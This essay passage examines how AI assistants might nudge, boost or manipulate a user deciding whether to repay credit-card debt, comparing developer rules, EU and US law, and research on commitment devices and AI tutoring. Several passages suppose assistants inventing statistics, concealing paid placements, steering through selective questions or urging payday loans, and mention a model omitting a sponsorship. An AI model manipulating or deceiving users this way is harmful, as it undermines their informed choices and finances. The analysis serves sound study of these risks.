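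Read strictly, this rule excludes more than commercial tricks. Someone who chooses the words "this costs you $240" because people mind losses more than gains is using a bias, even if the aim is to offset Sam's present bias. The constitution has no clear exception for using biases in the user's favour. Claude could still say the same true sentence simply to explain the interest.

Anthropic says companies that build on Claude may restrict what it discusses but may not turn it against its users' basic interests. A bank could therefore limit its assistant to the bank's own products, but could not have it falsely tell a customer that no cheaper card exists. It is less clear whether the assistant must volunteer that the bank earns a commission, because a company may have legitimate reasons to keep some information confidential.

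OpenAI's corresponding document is its Model Spec. The December 2025 version forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, whether by manipulating them psychologically, concealing relevant facts or emphasising facts selectively. It also says the assistant must not have revenue for OpenAI as a goal, and commits OpenAI not to let anyone use its models to undermine human autonomy. If a request seems to conflict with a user's wider goals, the assistant may say so, but should respect the user's decision. Like Claude, ChatGPT could mention Sam's debt once and then look for flights.

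The Model Spec's rule against the assistant having its own agenda doesn't stop a bank from telling it to favour the bank's loans, because that agenda is the bank's. Other parts of the Model Spec, including its rules on honesty, limit what the bank can ask for. But OpenAI applies some of its transparency commitments only to its own consumer products, and encourages other developers to follow them without requiring it. Sam may therefore be better protected in ChatGPT than in a bank's app that uses the same model.

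Neither document is proof of how a model behaves. Claude 4.5 Opus shows that a model can refuse to promote harmful loans and still leave out a sponsorship that a customer would want to know about. That model came out before Anthropic published the constitution, so the omission doesn't show that current models break the rules. Users also can't enforce these documents, and the companies can rewrite them.

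### What the law forbids

If Sam lived in the European Union, the AI Act would apply. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The prohibition applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or others.

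The Act's harm condition excludes much of what might happen to Sam. If the assistant invents a statistic and Sam repays the card, Sam is better off, so the Act doesn't prohibit the lie. Even if the lie leads Sam to spend the refund, a $240 loss may not count as significant harm. The case would be stronger if the bank did this to thousands of customers, since the article also covers harm to groups and, according to the Act's preamble, harm can build up over time.

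Article 5(1)(b) prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities that result from age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation", again only where significant harm is likely. Present bias, which most people have to some degree, isn't on this list. The article could apply to an assistant that promotes payday loans to people who can't pay their rent. In its February 2025 guidelines on the prohibited practices, the European Commission gives the similar example of an algorithm that targets advertisements for predatory financial products at people in poor areas who are in dire financial need.

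The Commission also explains that the ban does not cover lawful persuasion that is transparent and respects people's autonomy. A system can break the ban without anyone intending it, for example if it learned manipulative techniques in training.

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act seems more useful to Sam because it doesn't require significant harm. It bars online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. But the Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and spreads it to the public, such as a social network or marketplace, so the article probably doesn't cover a private conversation between Sam and a bank's assistant. It also excludes practices that older European laws on unfair commercial practices and data protection already cover.

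Those older laws may be Sam's best protection. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits companies from misleading consumers in ways likely to change what an average consumer buys. If a bank's assistant invented a statistic to sell Sam a loan, the bank would probably break this law even if Sam lost only a few euros. The directive also bans search results that conceal paid placement, although it is unclear when an assistant's answer counts as a search result.

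The Commission has planned a further law, the Digital Fairness Act, to deal with dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalisation. Its 2026 work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of the year. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text before the law could protect anyone.

The United States has no general federal law on manipulation by AI, but the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices. Wu and colleagues cite a 2020 FTC complaint against a company that presented its rankings as objective without disclosing that it ranked options by how much it was paid. An assistant would be doing much the same thing if it claimed to compare the whole market but put a bank's loan first because the bank had paid for the placement.

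The table compares how the developers' rules and Article 5 of the AI Act would probably treat five answers to Sam.

| What the assistant does | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec | Article 5 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends repaying and explains the interest | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it |
| Invents "most people like you repay" | Forbids it | Forbids it | Allows it, since Sam comes to no harm |
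| Invents "most people like you take our loan" | Forbids it | Forbids it | Forbids it only if significant harm is likely |
| Discusses only the bank's own products, and makes this clear | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it |
| Urges a payday loan on a Sam who can't pay the rent | Forbids it, because it harms Sam | Probably forbids it | May forbid it, depending on the tactics and the harm |

The developers mainly restrict the means of influence, while the AI Act's prohibitions also depend on what the influence leads to. The developers' rules are therefore much stricter about lies told for Sam's own good. The Act is narrower, but a prohibited practice can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

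### Required reminders to take a break

Lawmakers can also use nudges to counter a provider's influence. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default show a clear reminder at least every three hours in a continuing conversation. The reminder must tell the user to take a break and state that the chatbot isn't human. A New York law, in force since November 2025, requires companion chatbots to remind users of any age at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a human, but doesn't require them to suggest a break.

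California's reminder is itself a nudge, because it is meant to change behaviour and the user can freely ignore it. It is also paternalistic, though paternalism towards children is the least controversial kind. SB 243 wouldn't help Sam, who is an adult. It wouldn't cover the bank's assistant either, because it excludes chatbots that companies use only for customer service.

The reminder probably won't inconvenience users much, but it may not help them much either. A teenager who talks to a chatbot for two hours every evening may never see one. An earlier draft of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to avoid giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals, one of the techniques on Joshi and colleagues' list. Legislators removed this requirement and kept the reminder, so operators can still encourage long conversations as long as they occasionally suggest stopping.

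The provider also designs the reminder. OpenAI introduced one in ChatGPT before California's rule took effect. Joshi and colleagues criticise its layout, which shows "Keep chatting" on a large black button and the option to leave as plain text reading "This was helpful". A user who wants to stop might not realise that this text closes the conversation. SB 243 requires the reminder to be clear and conspicuous, but it doesn't require the option to leave to be as prominent as the option to stay.

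## Strengthening the user's own judgement instead of steering it

A reminder to take a break may get someone to stop once, but it doesn't make them better at noticing when to stop. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) use the word "boost" for an intervention that targets people's competences instead of their immediate behaviour. People can then use the new skill for their own ends, or not use it at all.

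One boost for Sam would be the rule of 72. *Boosting* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2025) lists it among simple rules that help people understand compound interest. Dividing 72 by a yearly percentage growth rate gives roughly the number of years a sum takes to double. At 24%, a debt that Sam never pays down doubles in about three years. Once Sam knows the rule, Sam can apply it to any later loan without help, and can still decide that a trip is worth the interest.

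### Two tests for a boost

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff suggest a test for distinguishing nudges from boosts, which is to remove the intervention. If people go back to their old behaviour, it was probably a nudge, and if the change lasts, it was more likely a boost. A second test is whether the intervention needs the person's cooperation. A default can work on someone who never notices it, but a person has to pay attention to learn the rule of 72.

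Clearer statistics are a borderline case. In an example from Herzog and Hertwig, 10% of a clinic's walk-in patients have sepsis. Of those with sepsis, 80% show certain symptoms, and so do 10% of those without it. The chance that a patient with the symptoms has sepsis is easier to see with 100 patients. Eight of the ten with sepsis have the symptoms, as do nine of the other 90, so the chance is 8 in 17, or 47%. Presenting the figures this way is a short-term boost because it helps with one decision. In 2001 the psychologists Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer taught people to convert percentages into such counts themselves. The participants' performance had not dropped fifteen weeks later, so the training counts as a long-term boost.

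| Measure | Does the effect last once it ends? | Must Sam cooperate? | What is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank sends the refund to the card by default | Usually not | No | A nudge |
| Save More Tomorrow | Probably not | To join, but not to continue | A nudge, according to Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff |
| A reminder about the debt | Usually not | A little, by reading it and acting | An educative nudge or a short-term boost |
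| "$20 a month" in place of "24% a year" | Usually not | A little | An educative nudge or a short-term boost |
| Learning the rule of 72 | Yes, if Sam remembers it | Yes | A long-term boost |

Neither test is enough alone. A false belief can outlast the lie that caused it, and a default that runs for years may create a lasting habit. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff say that a nudge with such lasting effects has become a boost, but someone who acquired the habit without noticing may understand no more than before. It seems better to reserve the word "boost" for cases that pass both tests.

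*Tutorial. A Behavioral Analysis of Rationality, Nudging, and Boosting* treats boosts of this kind as the same as Sunstein's educative nudges, such as warnings and reminders. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff reply that a government can require a clear label in some places, but a skill also works in the many places where companies arrange the choices. This is an advantage for Sam, who may use a bank's assistant one day and a travel site's the next.

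### Nudges that people set for themselves

*Self-nudging and the citizen choice architect* (Reijula and Hertwig, 2020) argues that people can turn many nudges into self-nudges, which they use to design their own surroundings. Someone might keep chocolate on a high shelf or turn off a phone's notifications.

Sam could do this with an assistant. A month before the refund, Sam writes, "If I ask about holidays before the card is clear, show me what I owe first." When the refund arrives, Sam asks for flights to Lisbon. The assistant replies, "You asked me to show you what you owe first. It's $1,000 at 24%. Do you still want flights?" Sam says yes, and the assistant searches. The bank could have used the same words, but here Sam chose both the aim and the method.

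An app called one sec works in a similar way. Users list the apps they want to open less often, and one sec makes them wait a few seconds before each one opens. According to Herzog and Hertwig, this led people to open those apps 57% less often after six weeks, and users were more satisfied with their use of social media. They had chosen to install one sec, so we can't infer how it would affect people who hadn't.

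A short pause is unlikely to help Sam as much with the refund. Many people open a social media app out of habit and barely want to, so a few seconds' delay can be enough to stop them. But on the day the refund arrives, Sam values spending it $132 more than repaying the debt, and so may need something harder to undo.

### Commitment devices

A commitment device makes a tempting option harder or impossible to take later. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested one with a bank in the Philippines. They surveyed 1,777 current and former customers, then offered a random 710 of them an account that locked their savings until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, so the main reason to open it was the restriction on withdrawals.

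Of those customers, 202 (28%) opened the account. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more in the group offered the account, including those who refused it, than in the control group. Women whose answers to hypothetical questions suggested present bias were more likely to sign up, as we would expect if some of them knew they had this bias and wanted help with it.

In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers in the Philippines a stricter contract. Smokers who signed put their own money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got the money back, and those who failed lost it to charity. Only 11% accepted, but the group that received the offer was 3 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, and the difference remained in a surprise test at 12 months. If the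 offer affected only those who signed, it raised their chance of passing by about 27 percentage points.

The smokers' improvement lasted after the contract ended, so it passes the first test for a boost. But they may have stayed off cigarettes because their cravings had faded, without getting better at self-control in general.

So few people sign up partly because some don't want to save more or stop smoking, and others may need the money or distrust the bank. Some may also underestimate their own present bias. Suppose Sam can hand over a deposit a month early and get it back on the day of the refund only by repaying the card. Any deposit above $132 will keep Sam to the plan, but Sam will see a reason to make one only if Sam expects to be tempted not to repay. Anyone whose β is above about 0.81 repays on the day without help, so if Sam wrongly forecasts a β of 0.9, the deposit will seem pointless.

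A forecast that is only slightly wrong can be worse. If Sam expects a β of 0.75, spending seems only $70 better than repaying, so an $80 deposit looks like enough. When the day comes, the gap is $132, so Sam spends the refund and loses the $80 too. This seems to happen in practice. In *When Commitment Fails* (2020), the economist Anett John describes another trial in the Philippines, in which savers chose their own penalty for missing instalments. Of those who signed up, 55% defaulted, and she thinks this was most likely because they had set their penalties too low.

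A commitment can also hold Sam to a plan that no longer makes sense. Suppose a lock on the refund normally saves Sam $240, but costs $600 in late fees and expensive borrowing if Sam loses the job and can't pay the rent. The lock is worth having only if the chance of losing the job is below about 29%.

An emergency exit would help, but it is hard to design. If it requires only a tedious form, Sam will fill it in to pay for a holiday in Lisbon. Requiring evidence works better, because someone who is merely tempted won't have any. The Philippine bank released savings early in an emergency if the customer had proof, such as a hospital bill. If Sam wrote, "Send the refund to the card, and don't let me change my mind," the assistant could ask, "What if you lose your job first?" Sam could then agree that a redundancy letter would cancel the instruction.

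But people can't document every good reason to change course. Sam may think carefully during the month and conclude that seeing an old friend matters more than $240. Under a binding commitment, this counts the same as a lapse. Binding commitments therefore suit decisions like quitting smoking, which people seldom have a good reason to reverse, better than decisions about spending.

### An assistant that asks questions

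Koralus, who denies that steering is inevitable, proposes an assistant that helps people reach their own judgements. He thinks people will need AI to cope with the number of decisions they face, but that an assistant which frames those decisions may replace their priorities with someone else's. His model is a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure a student has faced the main questions about a subject and helps the student work through them. The student may finish the course without knowing what the tutor believes.

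According to Koralus, a question can change people's minds while leaving the judgement to them. Suppose you think looking at your watch tells you the time. Someone asks whether you would know it was noon if the watch had stopped but happened to show twelve. Most people conclude that they wouldn't, and may revise their view of what knowledge is. It doesn't matter who asked, because they have seen the problem for themselves.

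He calls the goal "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek word for asking. A judgement is in equilibrium if it would stay the same whichever of the relevant questions the person considered. People don't have to consider every question, because they would then never decide anything. He says someone enjoying dinner with friends has no duty to ask whether even lovelier friends are sitting at another table.

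When Sam asks this assistant for flights to Lisbon, it asks questions without recommending anything. It first asks what Sam planned to do with the money before it came. Sam had planned to pay off the credit card, so the assistant asks what has changed. If Sam answers, "Nothing, I've just had an awful week," Sam may decide that a bad week is a poor reason to pay $240 in interest. If Sam answers that a friend is about to leave Lisbon for good, that is a reason to go that Sam didn't consider when making the plan last month, and the assistant should look for flights.

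Sam can answer each question honestly and still want the trip more. Koralus could accept this because the judgement would be Sam's own, but someone who wants the assistant to correct Sam's bias would think the assistant had failed.

Questions can also steer. Koralus admits that a manipulator can look much like a philosopher, and gives the example of a food delivery app that asks hurried customers whether they have seen what is most popular today. The question may make them afraid of missing out, and they wouldn't choose for that reason if they had time to think. "Don't you deserve a break?" could steer Sam in the same way. Even neutral questions can steer him if the assistant asks about the debt but never about the friend.

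Koralus's remedy is that the assistant must itself be trying to find the truth. Users can't easily check this, but a developer could run a narrower test by simulating one Sam who leans towards the trip and another who leans towards repaying, then comparing how hard the assistant questions each. If it questions only the first one hard, it is steering Sam towards repaying. Steering may sometimes be justified, since someone about to take out a payday loan needs more questions than someone about to pay one off, but the developer should then disclose it.

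Koralus also wants users to own and control these assistants, so that no company or government can change which questions they ask. He doubts that anyone would willingly buy an agent that confronts them with gruesome warnings. The Philippine customers who chose a locked account partly answer this doubt, because they accepted an unwelcome restriction to reach their own goal. But Koralus only argues for his design and does not report a trial of it.

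### Choosing how much guidance to receive

People differ in how much questioning they want, and the same person may want more when the subject is money than when it is dinner. Anderson and colleagues propose three roles, concierge, collaborator and coach, which would respond differently to the same request. Suppose Sam types, "Find me flights to Lisbon." A concierge lists flights. A collaborator asks about dates and budget, and works out what the trip would cost with Sam's credit card still unpaid. A coach reminds Sam of an earlier request to be challenged until the card is paid off, and asks why Sam wants to go now.

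The right role for the assistant can change during a conversation. Anderson and colleagues want the assistant to watch for patterns such as repeated requests for reassurance or reliance on it for ordinary decisions. It could then point out the pattern and ask whether the user would like it to take a different role. If Sam has asked five times whether the trip is a good idea, Sam may prefer a collaborator to more reassurance.

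They concede that defaults and labels would still steer people's choice of role. If every account starts with the concierge, many users will never try the coach. Requiring a choice at the start would avoid the default, but the label "coach" would still attract more people than "critic". Choosing a role also isn't a boost, because after a year with a coach, Sam may be no better at handling money alone. To build that skill, the assistant would have to reduce its help as Sam learned, perhaps by asking Sam to estimate the interest before giving the figure.

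### Do people learn from an assistant?

The best evidence on what people retain comes from teaching. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey. In each session, pupils practised mathematics problems and then took an exam without notes or AI. Some practised with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, others with a version that gave hints and avoided giving the answer, and a control group with only their books and notes.

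| Help during practice | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | About the same |

Pupils with the plain chatbot often asked it for the answer, and they didn't realise they had learned less. This is fairly direct evidence for McCord's worry that judgement weakens when people don't use it, though it covers a few sessions rather than years. The hints largely prevented the harm, but pupils who received them did no better in the exam than those who had practised without AI. The hint version's instructions also included the correct solutions and teachers' advice about common mistakes, so we can't attribute the whole difference to withholding answers.

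*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) reports better results from an AI tutor, which it compared with well-taught classes in a Harvard physics course. Each of 194 students learned one topic with the tutor at home and another in class. The tutor took them through the material step by step, following lessons the instructors had designed. The typical student learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. The researchers tested students soon after each lesson, so they didn't measure how much students remembered months later.

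An assistant that mostly asks questions also did well in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial by Google and the education company Eedi with 165 pupils in British schools. Google's LearnLM model drafted messages for human tutors to check, and the tutors sent about three-quarters of them with almost no changes. Pupils who got this help then solved 66% of the first problems on the next topic, compared with 61% for those helped by human tutors alone. This is encouraging, but the trial was small, Google was testing its own model, and a person supervised every message.

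Adults can lose out in the same way as the Turkish pupils. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library they didn't know. Those with an AI assistant weren't significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations tended to score higher than those who let it write the code. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn.

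None of these trials tested whether an assistant can teach people to make better decisions about money. Mathematics has right answers that an exam can test, but Sam could learn to calculate interest perfectly and still spend the refund. For a fair test, researchers would teach some people with a questioning assistant, take it away, and look at their debts and their own goals a year later. Herzog and Hertwig acknowledge that very few studies have followed any boost over the long term.

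### The effort of learning

Learning takes effort, and many of the people who could benefit from a boost are tired or short of time. Someone with two jobs who has to choose a loan tonight may need a good default more than a lesson. Herzog and Hertwig accept that boosts don't work for people who lack ability or motivation, and that boosts may therefore increase inequality.

Present bias makes this worse, because the effort comes now and the benefit later. Suppose a course on managing money takes an hour of Sam's time, which is worth $30. By the formula used for the pension form, Sam keeps putting the course off unless it brings in more than about $12.86 a month. A course worth $10 a month would make up for the lost time in three months, but Sam never takes it. Kim, who needs it less, would take it at once.

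A shorter lesson needs to bring less benefit to be worthwhile. If an assistant teaches Sam the rule of 72 in two minutes, when Sam is already asking about a loan, the lesson costs $1 and has to bring only about 43 cents a month. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff favour teaching people a skill at the moment they need it, and say that some boosts take only a few minutes. An assistant is well placed to do this, provided Sam can skip the lesson on a bad day.

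In *Paternalism after behavioral economics*, Sunstein (2026) thinks the case against paternalism is strong when people differ, are well informed and have no behavioural biases. These people need boosts least. Boosts are meant to make more people well informed and unbiased, but that depends on their effects lasting, and the evidence for this is still thin. Until there is more, teaching Sam about interest is a poor reason to remove a pension default that already works.

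Companies can also use teaching as an excuse. Herzog and Hertwig report that credit card companies have pushed for financial literacy lessons in schools, which critics see as an attempt to avoid regulation. A bank could teach Sam the rule of 72 and still have its assistant offer a loan whenever Sam looks at flights. If Sam then borrowed too much, the bank could say that Sam had known the cost.
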